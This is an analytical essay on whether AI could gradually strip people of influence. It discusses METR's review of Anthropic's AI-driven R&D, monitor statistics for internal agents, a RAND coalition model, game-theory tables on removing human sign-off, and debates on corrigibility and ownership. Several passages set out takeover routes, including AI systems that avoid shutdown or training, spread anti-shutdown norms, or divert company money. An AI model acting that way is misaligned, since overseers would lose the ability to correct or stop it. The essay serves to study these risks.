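METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. But staff mostly used the models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that human researchers remain in control, and quotes METR as seeing "some signs" of fully autonomous contributions soon playing a larger role.

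Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR still reached its own judgment. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

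The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic has the same problem as the hammer company with its purchasing manager, and competition gives it the same reason to let people check less.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened everything they did before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases. At this scale, people supervise mainly by deciding what the monitors look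 for. That could still give them a great deal of control, but only if the monitors catch what people would have wanted to stop.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated on the pace of progress. If this means Anthropic would delegate less to AI, it fits the prediction that competition drives delegation. But the figures come from one company that mainly writes software, which is unusually easy for AI to write and for people to test. A hospital or a tax office might delegate much more slowly.

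### A way to count who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, try to measure the loss of influence itself. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

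Suppose a committee of five managers approves the hammer company's largest purchases by majority vote. Any three managers who agree can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change this.

- **People drop out of the decision.** The company automates the work of two managers and removes them from the committee. Any two of the remaining three can now decide. Every minimal coalition still consists of people, but fewer people count.
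- **AI systems join the deciding group.** The company gives the two empty seats to AI systems. There are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. If a third seat goes to an AI system, none does. The two remaining managers cannot pass anything without an AI vote, while the three AI systems can outvote them.
- **AI sets the options.** All five managers keep their votes, but software picks three suppliers out of forty for them to consider. A count of votes would show no change, even though the managers can no longer choose the other 37.

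The committee also shows how a steady process can have sudden effects. When AI has two seats, the three managers can still overrule the software if they vote together. They lose that ability when AI gets a third seat, although this change is no bigger than the one before.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Either a human dictator or an AI system would fit that description, so measuring who belongs to the coalition is essential. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from an end state with AI in control. The AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

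This offers a way to describe a loss of influence but no evidence that one is under way. It is also easier to apply to a committee than to an economy. Nobody votes on what translators earn, so someone must first decide who belongs to the "group" that sets their pay. And if a manager approves each of the software's orders after a three-second glance, it is unclear whether the software is her tool, a voter or the one setting her options. Two careful researchers could classify the same office differently and get different answers.

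### Does anyone collect the indicators?

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking some simpler measures: how often people override an AI system's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. He says changes in these measures over time matter most.

No one appears to collect these figures across the economy or government. Moon and Boudreaux write that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. RAND is still developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect people's part in decisions. Anthropic's index comes fairly close to measuring the scope of AI's authority, but only for one company. Its rate of blocked decisions resembles an override rate, except that software does the blocking. Surveys of executives, such as Deloitte's, again measure only the use of AI in decisions.

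A fall in override rates would also be ambiguous. Imagine that the purchasing manager corrects 50 of the software's orders in January and 5 in December. If the software made 60 mistakes in January and 6 in December, she is still catching the same share of them. If it made 60 in both months, she has largely stopped checking. An employer could find out which had happened by planting a few deliberate errors and seeing how many she catches, much as airport security staff are tested with bags containing fake weapons.

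### What would count for the hypothesis, and what against it?

Many findings are consistent with human influence already falling but don't support that hypothesis much. Rising use of AI is one example, because people may use a tool heavily and stay in charge of it. Rising wages don't count strongly against the hypothesis, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for years before they collapse. The useful observations are those that would differ if people were keeping their influence.

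| What to observe | For the hypothesis | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in AI advice | Reviewers catch fewer each year | Reviewers keep catching them as AI use grows |
| Time for each decision | Shrinks until people cannot read what they approve | Stays long enough for important decisions |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | The gap spreads to experienced workers and survives adjustment for education | The gap closes while AI use continues to grow |
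| Workers' bargaining power | Strikes in automated industries stop winning concessions | Strikes still work, even with a lower labour share |
| Public policy | Governments drop popular limits on AI after lobbying by automated firms | Governments pass such limits and enforce them |
| Attempts to take decisions back | Organisations want to reverse a delegation and find that they cannot | They reverse it at a cost they can bear |

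The last row is probably the most informative, because the hypothesis concerns a lasting loss. A company that delegates its purchasing to AI, dislikes the results and puts the manager back in charge within a month has lost very little. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean keeping the necessary staff and knowledge. A hospital could test this by allocating beds without AI for a week each year and recording what went wrong. If many organisations that wanted to pass such tests found them harder every year, that would be much stronger evidence for gradual disempowerment than anything in the labour statistics. The hypothesis would look considerably weaker if organisations kept passing them while AI did more and more of the work.

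The evidence as of late 2026 covers only parts of this table. The hiring gap has widened but has not spread to experienced workers, and half of it may reflect education. Within Anthropic, AI does far more of the work than it did at the start of the year, but people still direct it. These are early signs of delegation and perhaps of weaker demand for beginners, but they do not yet show a lasting loss of influence. Such a loss could begin unnoticed because so few of the right measurements exist.

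## Why might well-aligned AI systems fail to prevent it?

Firms currently have a selfish reason to let people check what AI systems do, because the systems' mistakes cost money. Successful alignment research would remove much of that reason. The hammer company's software would order what the company wanted, report its own errors and switch off on command, so the company would gain little by paying a manager to approve the orders.

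Solving alignment would prevent the great harm that misaligned systems could do, but it might also make gradual disempowerment a more pressing problem.

### How obedient systems can produce unwanted results

An aligned AI system serves its principal, so the hammer company's software takes the interests of the purchasing manager, the steelworkers or the town into account only if the company wants it to. The company's rivals have aligned software too, and they all use it to compete for customers. If every company asks its software for cheaper and faster orders, purchasing managers could become unnecessary across the whole industry, even though no company asked for that.

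A crowd at a football match can end up in a similar position. Anyone who stands up gets a better view, but once everybody is standing, nobody sees any better than before, even though each person's legs did exactly what that person wanted.

Competition often has good results, as when competing bakeries make bread cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between users of AI to turn out worse because people will lose their implicit influence along the way, and so find it harder to correct a bad result.

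In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz splits the problem into two phases. In phase 1, people must align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. In phase 2, people must find a stable way to control the future even though AI is better than they are at essentially everything. He points out that phase 2 can go wrong even if no AI system is misaligned, disobeys its instructions or conspires with other systems.

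Mowshowitz also adds an assumption he thinks Kulveit and colleagues left unstated, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because this is more efficient. A company might tell its software to maximise profit and leave it alone for a year. The software would still be aligned, because it would be doing what the company intended, but nobody at the company would be making the decisions. Competition may stop owners from directing their AI systems even when alignment makes it possible.

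### The hammer game with unreliable software

The earlier game between two hammer companies assumed that the ordering software worked well. Suppose instead that it is unreliable, so a company loses 5 to botched orders whenever it removes human sign-off. The payoffs are then as follows, with the company's first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival removes sign-off |
|---|---|---|
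| **Company keeps sign-off** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **Company removes sign-off** | 9, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the rival keeps sign-off, the company gets 10 by keeping it too and 9 by removing it. If the rival removes sign-off, the company gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by removing it. Keeping sign-off is better either way, so both companies keep it and each get 10.

Better alignment reduces the cost of AI mistakes. If a company gains 4 by removing human sign-off, before counting the cost of mistakes, it will remove sign-off as soon as mistakes cost less than 4.

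| Cost of mistakes without sign-off | What both companies do | What each company gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep sign-off | 10 |
| 3 | Remove sign-off | 5 |
| 1 | Remove sign-off | 7 |
| 0 | Remove sign-off | 8 |

The companies do worst when the software is only just good enough to leave alone. Further improvements help them, but even perfect software leaves each company with 8, less than the 10 it had when the software was bad.

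The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The company pays for sign-off to catch bad orders, and as a side effect, sign-off keeps a person in charge. Once the software stops making bad orders, the company has to decide whether keeping a person in charge is worth the money by itself, and its rival may decide that it isn't.

This effect disappears if companies don't bear the cost of their software's mistakes. Suppose customers bear 3 of the 5 and the company bears only 2. The company will then remove sign-off even while the software is bad. Better alignment won't change that decision, but it will spare customers a lot of harm. So alignment encourages delegation only where fear of mistakes is holding companies back, and elsewhere it makes delegation safer.

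### Would governments resist the pressure?

A government could in principle require both companies to keep sign-off. David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's who used to lead an alignment-testing team at Anthropic, doubts that governments would hold out for long. He explained why to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025.

Duvenaud expects politicians who use AI advisers to do their jobs better, and voters to feel better represented, at least in the short run. Over time, politicians may do little more than pass on what their AI systems recommend. Candidates will promise to protect jobs and to keep people involved in decisions, but he thinks they will have no workable way to slow automation. Voters will keep electing such candidates and being disappointed. He worries less about one party entrenching itself than about competitive pressure forcing whichever party wins to disempower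 the population.

He also expects governments to become less tolerant of protest. At present most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people were free all day and had AI systems to help them organise, he thinks a state that let them protest as freely as today would collapse. Governments would also lose one reason to allow freedom, since they would no longer need people to move around for work.

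Wiblin pointed out that people would be losing their political power just when they had more time and ability to make trouble than ever. Duvenaud agreed and said this is why governments would crack down. But his reasons for expecting repression don't rule out concessions. A government could also give protesters some of what they want, which a rich automated economy would make easier to afford.

He puts the chance of "doom" at 70–80%, meaning that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment gets some way and then alignment fails after all, or a much faster takeover happens, so the figure is not an estimate of how often aligned AI would lead to disaster. It also depends on his values. He says it would be only 5% or 10% if he thought flourishing competition was good in itself, even without humans.

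### Eight routes past the off switch

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) examines how people could permanently lose their influence even if they could turn AI systems off. An off switch seems like a good defence against all of this because it would let people take their decisions back, however far a society had drifted.

GideonF assumes that researchers have found a way to make AI systems, including very powerful ones, shut down without resisting when asked and do roughly what their principals want. The post describes eight simplified routes to permanent disempowerment, by which GideonF means that humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the state or direction of civilisation.

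GideonF wrote the post as an interim summary of a draft paper during ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), a summer research programme, and shared it to invite criticism. It is a conceptual exercise, so it can show that a route is conceivable but not that it is likely. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit mentored GideonF, so the post is not an independent check on the original argument.

Two of the routes depend on the principals:

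- **Concentrated power.** A few people end up holding all the off switches, such as the board of a fully automated company or a dictator who no longer needs soldiers or workers.
- **Voluntary handover.** Principals give up their switches. They might become attached to their AI systems, think it wrong to shut them down, or want to protect a religion from their own later doubts. A board member might fear that her colleagues would press the switch at the wrong moment.

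Three depend on how AI systems are aligned:

- **Misaligned systems.** Competing developers build power-seeking AI anyway, or a method that aligned early systems fails on stronger ones.
- **Legal lock-in.** Legislators give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, perhaps in a part of the constitution that nobody can amend.
- **Cultural drift.** AI systems produce more and more of the culture, and the idea that nobody should shut them down spreads to people and to other AI systems. Systems that avoid shutdown run for longer, so they have more chances to spread it.

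The other three depend on the wider system in which people and AI systems operate. Shutdown may cost too much, organisations that use their off switches may lose out to those that don't, and people may never manage to act together.

Not all eight routes count against the idea that alignment would be enough. If developers build misaligned systems, alignment has failed, and if a dictator holds the only switch, at least one human is still in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that the most convincing versions of the hypothesis either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among humans. The three routes that depend on the wider system are the best test of that criticism, because in their simplest form they require neither misalignment nor a concentration of human power.

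### Why people might leave the switch alone

Shutting AI down could become too harmful. A hospital might use AI to allocate beds, order drugs and plan shifts. In the first year, switching it off would disrupt work for a week. Ten years later, the staff who knew how to do the work by hand might have retired, and suppliers' AI systems might accept orders only from other machines. The hospital could still switch its AI off, but patients would die. GideonF expects something similar across society, as the world becomes too complex for backup methods to handle. People who profit from the arrangement would lobby to keep it, and might come to defend it for its own sake even after its downsides had grown dramatically.

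However, people can take decisions back gradually instead of switching everything off at once. If the hospital's AI is aligned, the managers can tell it to train new staff and hand back bed allocation one ward at a time. The hospital would run less efficiently for a few years, but it could survive that if no competitor took its patients and funding in the meantime. The disruption of taking decisions back is therefore a weak explanation for permanent disempowerment on its own, and competition has to explain much of it.

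Competition could also make it too risky to use what GideonF calls the veto, the principal's power to shut a system down. A company that uses its veto may have to put people back in charge of work that the machines do better. It might also use the veto to change its own behavior, for instance to treat its customers better at the expense of profit. In both cases it falls behind companies that never use theirs. Eventually, the companies still in business either are afraid to use their veto or have no people in charge at all.

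A rarely used veto can still matter. A company board that dismisses its chief executive once in twenty years has some influence over every chief executive in between, because they want to keep their jobs. GideonF, however, assumes AI systems that are neutral about being shut down, so the threat of shutdown wouldn't influence them. An aligned system doesn't need to be threatened, because if the board wants the company to treat its customers better, it can say so. But competition from rivals that put profit first may keep the board from giving that instruction.

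Both of these problems would largely go away if all the principals agreed to use their vetoes together, because then nobody would lose to anyone else. For that reason, GideonF does not count a world of automated organisations as permanently disempowered while such an agreement is still possible. The third route is that people never reach one. Each principal does best by using its veto last, because its automated organisation can outcompete the others in the meantime. AI systems would probably conduct much of the negotiation, and developers may have decided years earlier, when they first aligned those systems, how they would bargain and how much risk they would accept.

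GideonF suggests that this could be a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. This matters because players who meet repeatedly can punish cheating. Suppose the two hammer companies play the original game, with reliable software, every year. Each promises to keep sign-off for as long as the other does, and to remove it permanently if the other ever removes it. A company that cheats gets 14 instead of 10 in the first year, but 8 instead of 10 in every later year. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values each year's payoff at least two-thirds as much as the previous year's. Neither company needs a law or a contract, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

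The promise breaks down if a company can drive its rival out of business by cheating for one year, because the rival won't be around to punish it. The promise is also harder to keep when there are hundreds of companies and nobody can watch them all. Whether people can coordinate therefore depends heavily on how quickly a small lead becomes permanent, which aligning the software does not determine.

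In a comment on the post, David Manheim questions whether people have the kind of control that GideonF fears they will lose. A majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a particular data centre. Power is already concentrated, and Manheim thinks this has had little to do with AI so far. Krueger replies that AI has played some part in the last couple of years, and that older technologies for processing information and modelling people also helped to turn money into influence. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asks whether people need to direct all of civilisation. They might control a smaller society of their own with plenty of resources, as a small country governs itself without running the world.

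Manheim is right that "humanity's control" is too vague to measure. But when a majority fails to close a data centre today, it is usually because other people, such as the owners or a court, prevent it. In the three routes that depend on the wider system, no group of people could close it without doing themselves more harm than they could bear. Nesov's suggestion is harder to answer, because many people might be happy to accept the world it describes. That world would be a mild case of relative disempowerment, and would stay mild only if the larger civilisation continued to leave the smaller one its land and energy.

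### Would corrigible AI solve the problem?

The reader who replied to Mowshowitz's post that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment was describing AI that works as an extension of its user. Using it would be like having artificial legs, whereas using an independent AI agent would be like having someone carry you. This is more ambitious than two other uses of the term. The word dates from 2014, when researchers proposed building highly capable AI systems that reliably want to help and cooperate with their programmers, even if the systems are not yet perfectly aligned, as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recounts. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) uses a narrower definition, which calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals.

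GideonF's systems nearly fit Hudson's definition. They accept shutdown, but the definition does not require them to help people decide when to shut them down. The eight routes therefore do not refute the reader's claim, which is about systems that would help people notice and correct mistakes.

The claim is strongest inside a single company. Corrigible software, in the reader's sense, would pick out the few orders that the purchasing manager would care about, explain them clearly and show her where it might be wrong. She would make better decisions than any manager does today, and much faster. In the original hammer game, a company gains customers by removing human sign-off because sign-off slows it down. If sign-off took very little time, removing it would gain few customers, and both companies could keep a person in charge.

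This would work as long as the manager knew something the software didn't, such as which risks the company is willing to take. But ordering software, unlike artificial legs, can operate without a person. Once it can predict the manager's answers almost perfectly, a rival company can stop asking its own manager and lose very little. Software that acts without its user may no longer be corrigible in the intended sense, but companies would still have to choose corrigible software over a faster alternative.

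Corrigible AI also extends the abilities of its user and nobody else. The hammer company's software would extend the abilities of whoever runs the company, who might use it to do without the manager. In another of Wiblin's interviews, Max Harms proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, because a second goal, such as curing cancer, would give them reasons to resist correction. The interview's summary calls the resulting agents "amoral", and they would help a user whether that user wanted to share power or seize it.

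In the same discussion, Duvenaud accepts that solving alignment might be enough, because an AI system that was really aligned with someone might find a way to rescue that person from destructive competition. But he isn't convinced that giving everyone a loyal AI adviser would solve collective action problems, in which people need to act together but each has a reason not to. He thinks the disagreement comes down to whether these problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

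Duvenaud gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to positions they can't back down from, which could prevent a settlement. The less sophisticated diplomats might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal in case it eventually disempowered the people they represent.

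He thinks the main question is how much it costs to coordinate. In the original game, the two hammer companies would each get 10 instead of 8 if they could make a binding agreement to keep sign-off, so they would make one if it cost each of them less than 2. AI might well reduce that cost. It could draft the agreement and check each company's records without showing them to the other. But it could also help a company hide its violations. And Duvenaud points out that competition operates on many levels, so the hammer companies might agree and then lose to a foreign industry that had made no such promise.

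He also credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, and others with the point that aligned AI systems would eventually start working on this problem for their principals. Once AI is better than people at designing institutions, it might find solutions nobody has thought of. This is a good reason for optimism, but it depends on which abilities AI develops first. If companies get software that can run their purchasing ten years before anyone gets software that can design a workable treaty, people may lose the power to follow AI's advice before they receive it.

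The objection weakens the argument but does not refute it, because neither the reader nor Duvenaud offers evidence about how highly capable AI systems would bargain. Strong corrigibility would remove much of the pressure to delegate inside organisations, which is a large part of the problem, but organisations might still compete with each other.

Researchers also don't know how to build such systems yet. The reader describes corrigibility as still at the conceptual stage. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes it as an especially difficult goal to train into an AI system, and one likely to get harder as systems become more capable. One obstacle, Hudson explains, is that a system that has only partly learned the intended goal will often have a reason to avoid further training, because it can usually achieve its current goal better if that goal doesn't change. Harms says that effectively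 nobody works on corrigibility full-time, and calls his own research agenda "extremely dangerous". These are reasons to doubt that this kind of alignment research will succeed, but they don't show whether success would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### What would system-wide alignment research study?

Kulveit and colleagues propose "ecosystem alignment", which is research on whole societies of humans and AI systems. Its central question is how people can keep their values and influence when many AI systems interact with one another and with human institutions. They suggest drawing on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems.

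In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes several early projects, including a Gradual Disempowerment Index. His co-author Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, is helping to develop it. The index would make vague claims measurable, such as the claim that people can no longer advocate for their own interests. Duvenaud thinks this is very hard because researchers have to define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened otherwise.

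Another approach uses language models to simulate a village or a small economy in more detail than ordinary economic models allow. To test the argument about principals, researchers could give every simulated company a perfectly obedient AI system, vary the number of companies and the cost of making agreements, and see when the simulated residents stop getting what they want. A commenter on GideonF's post similarly suggests looking for the boundary between stable human influence and runaway disempowerment as the number of AI systems grows and their alignment varies more. Duvenaud says today's simulations are still ridiculously oversimplified.

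He is also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT language models, and others on a "historical" language model. They want to train it only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and ask it how likely various newspaper headlines from 1940 are. Because they know what happened, they can adjust their method until the forecasts improve. They could then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. This might make forecasts of social change much better. But every economy and army in the test period depended on people, so a method that works well on the 1930s could still fail in the situation that matters most here, a world where people are no longer necessary.

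Whether any of this counts as alignment research is partly a matter of definition. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem", and has described civilisation's failure to serve human interests as a possible second alignment problem. He imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI system internally. Some people want its instructions to prioritise world peace and others want them to prioritise the country's own interests, so it gets a muddled mixture. Factions then compete to edit the instructions, and the system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised.

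Better technical alignment would make this system follow its instructions more faithfully, but it would not determine what those instructions should be. If alignment means that an AI system does what its principal intends, it would leave most of the government's problem unsolved, because the factions disagree about who the principal is. Under a broader definition, AI is aligned only if society as a whole continues to serve human interests. Alignment would then prevent gradual disempowerment by definition, but researchers would need to solve problems of law, politics and economics to achieve it.

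Some of the work counts as technical alignment research under either definition. Developers influence how an AI system bargains, how much risk it accepts and whether it tells its principal that a profitable decision will be hard to reverse. These traits could affect whether thousands of aligned systems help their principals reach agreements or lead them into a race. Researchers can study these traits in the laboratory now, but they can't make a company buy the more cooperative system if a more aggressive one earns more.

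## Could capital ownership and loyal AI advisers keep people in charge?

If the hammer company replaced its entire staff with AI, its shareholders would still receive the profits and elect the board, and they could sell their shares if they disliked how the company behaved. None of this requires a job, so ownership might keep people in charge of the economy even after their work has lost its value.

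Tom Davidson, who also studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI is aligned, he thinks it more likely that a few people will hold most of the power.

### Who would get the income?

Workers would lose their wages, but if AI systems can't own anything, all income would go to the human owners of capital, such as factories, land, shares and computer chips. These owners could have highly capable AI systems invest the money for them. Humans as a group would receive as large a share of income as before, although far fewer of them might receive it.

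Davidson expects AI systems to save little even if they could earn and keep wages. People can add AI workers by building more computers, so competition would push AI pay down towards the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

He also doesn't see why competition would lead people to let AI own things. A company whose software runs everything unsupervised can pay all its profit to human shareholders and compete just as well as one whose software keeps the profit. This is a gap in the original argument, because the pressure to cut costs and act faster explains why people would hand over decisions but not why they would hand over the profit.

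Davidson's claim that competition would push AI wages down to running costs is weaker. One commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson concedes that AI pay probably wouldn't fall that far, though he thinks it would come close.

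The commenter also suggests that AI systems' own consumption could be hard to tell apart from production. For example, an AI-run company might record a new data centre that mostly serves the AI system's own aims as a cost of making hammers, and a tax on AI income would miss it. Davidson agrees that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer. But an AI system that diverts its company's money is misaligned, so the argument doesn't show that the owners of aligned AI would lose out.

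Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that property protects people only as long as the state enforces their right to it. Davidson asks how that differs from today. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, says that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. A state that no longer needed people's work would also have less reason to respect their property. Large owners would probably be safer than small ones, because the state would depend on them for revenue.

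### The landowners who lost their lead

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that humans could start out owning all the capital and still lose control peacefully. He compares them with the landowning aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries those aristocrats had become a minor force at best, although they had seemed ideally placed to own the new economy. They had controlled politics and held most of the capital, and the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment.

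Millidge gives five reasons to expect something similar with AI.

1. The most valuable kind of capital changes. Factories earned far more than farmland, and AI may create new kinds of asset that today's owners don't hold.
2. Owners can't simply buy a slice of everything. Much of the growth comes from new companies, while index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, mostly hold established ones.
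3. Investors can't tell in advance what a new business is worth, so they can't claim all the value it creates. Some of it goes to whoever runs the business, which in this case could be independent AI systems.
4. Even small losses of this kind compound, and they compound sooner when the economy grows quickly.
5. Managers know more about a company than its shareholders do. People could keep their legal title long after AI managers had started to make all the real decisions.

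The British evidence supports his conclusion better than his explanation. According to a Macmillan history textbook, individual British landowners suffered little materially from the Industrial Revolution, although they declined as a class. Around 1850, over half of Britain's farmland still belonged to just a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century.

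*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tracks the wealth of Britain's hereditary peers through probate records, which list what people leave when they die. The peers' wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Businessmen with new titles were much richer than the old landed families, and their wealth hid some decline between the wars. That difference later disappeared, so the study attributes the peers' decline more to post-war politics and taxation than to anything peculiar to aristocrats. It links much of their loss of political influence to new parties and to limits on the powers of the House of Lords.

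British peers stayed rich long after the first factories opened, and political change caused much of their later decline. They lost power to other humans, whose work and military service the country needed. To displace human owners in the same way, AI systems would probably need similar leverage over the state.

The comparison also fails if owners have loyal AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay imagines aristocrats who owned some percentage of the capital and had the same percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Such aristocrats would probably have kept most of their share. Loyal AI advisers could find the new kinds of asset, and loyal AI managers would tell shareholders the truth. This greatly weakens Millidge's five reasons, provided that aligned AI systems perform as well as any others.

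Millidge thinks people can keep control if they prevent independent populations of AIs that copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He says this would not require stopping or pausing all AI, because companies have little direct reason to build such systems when obedient ones are more useful. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't, and expects companies to work quickly towards AI agents that can do the same.

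### What happens when AI-directed assets grow faster

The dispute between Davidson and Millidge is partly about growth rates. Suppose we divide the world's wealth into human-directed assets, which people or their loyal AI systems control, and AI-directed assets, which AI systems use for ends of their own. People direct 99% at the start, and their assets grow by 5% a year. If AI-directed assets grow at a yearly rate *g*, the human share after *t* years is

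99 × 1.05^*t* / (99 × 1.05^*t* + (1 + *g*)^*t*).

| Yearly growth of AI-directed assets | Human share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Time until the share falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99% | 99% | Never |
| 6% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.5% | About 485 years |
| 10% | 96.9% | 90.6% | 48.6% | About 99 years |
| 25% | 55.9% | 1.6% | Almost nothing | About 26 years |

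If AI-directed assets grow by 10% a year, people still control nine-tenths of all wealth after fifty years and might reasonably think that little has changed. They lose their majority about fifty years later. By then their own assets are worth more than 100 times their starting value, so people could lose relative power without suffering any hardship.

Even excellent investment advice might not close the gap. Suppose both kinds of asset earn 10% a year, but people spend half of their returns on houses, food and holidays while the AI systems reinvest everything. Human-directed assets then grow by only 5% a year, as in the third row. People could avoid this by spending less of their returns, which would be easy for someone with a fortune but hard for someone living on a small pension.

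The table also assumes that no wealth moves between the two groups. Millidge imagines that owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, which would halve it after 69 rounds. But wealth can flow back through rent or taxes, and small losses add up to total loss only if little of it does. If people also regained 3% of the AI-directed share in each round, their share would settle at 75%.

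If AI systems own nothing, as Davidson expects, there are no AI-directed assets to grow. But that would not help people who own nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and each person's share of the total stays fixed. Someone who starts with no capital would then have no way to earn any.

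### Would leaders let themselves lose power?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone toward disempowerment, including the people at the top. Davidson finds this hard to picture in practice. He expects a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few AI companies to matter most, with perhaps dozens of people in charge of them. If researchers have solved alignment, those people can ask a truthful AI system where events are heading. They would have strong selfish reasons to avoid losing power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as it did for the two hammer companies.

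Kulveit doubts that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation. For example, officials have collected customs in the name of England's kings since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no real say in what it does.

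He expects governments to align their AI systems with the state as an institution, which would leave officials approving whatever the systems propose. A government could instead make the systems loyal to the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist it. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice that they were becoming figureheads and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

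Another commenter points out that English and French kings did not lose their power quietly. Opponents beheaded Charles I and Louis XVI, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these earlier kings. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

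Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI system then take over his domain and act without restriction. Every leader who accepts gains an immediate advantage, which pressures the rest to accept too. Leaders who want to cooperate instead must agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

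Davidson answers that such a leader could hand his domain to an AI system that continued to represent him. The co-author's deeper worry is that safe AI systems will perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition will stop people from using alignment methods they already have. Everyone could plausibly lose power this way, but the systems in use would not be aligned, which weakens the claim that aligned AI would lead to disempowerment.

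### Is it bad to hand decisions to AI?

Davidson also objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might make better decisions by people's own standards. He thinks refusing its help could be a grave mistake, and compares people making decisions when such AI is available to a ten-year-old in charge of important choices.

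In the original hammer game, which already counts the value of staying in charge, both companies get 8 instead of 10 when they both remove human sign-off. Suppose the software also makes better decisions, worth 4 to any company that removes sign-off. Each company still does best by removing it whatever its rival does, but this is no longer a trap, because both now get 12 instead of the 10 they would get by keeping it. Davidson's disagreement is therefore mainly about the payoffs.

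His objection is strongest for decisions that people could go back to making themselves. A purchasing manager who lets good software place her orders has given up very little if she can start placing them herself again next month. If she can't, she is relying on the software to serve her interests even after her circumstances or values change.

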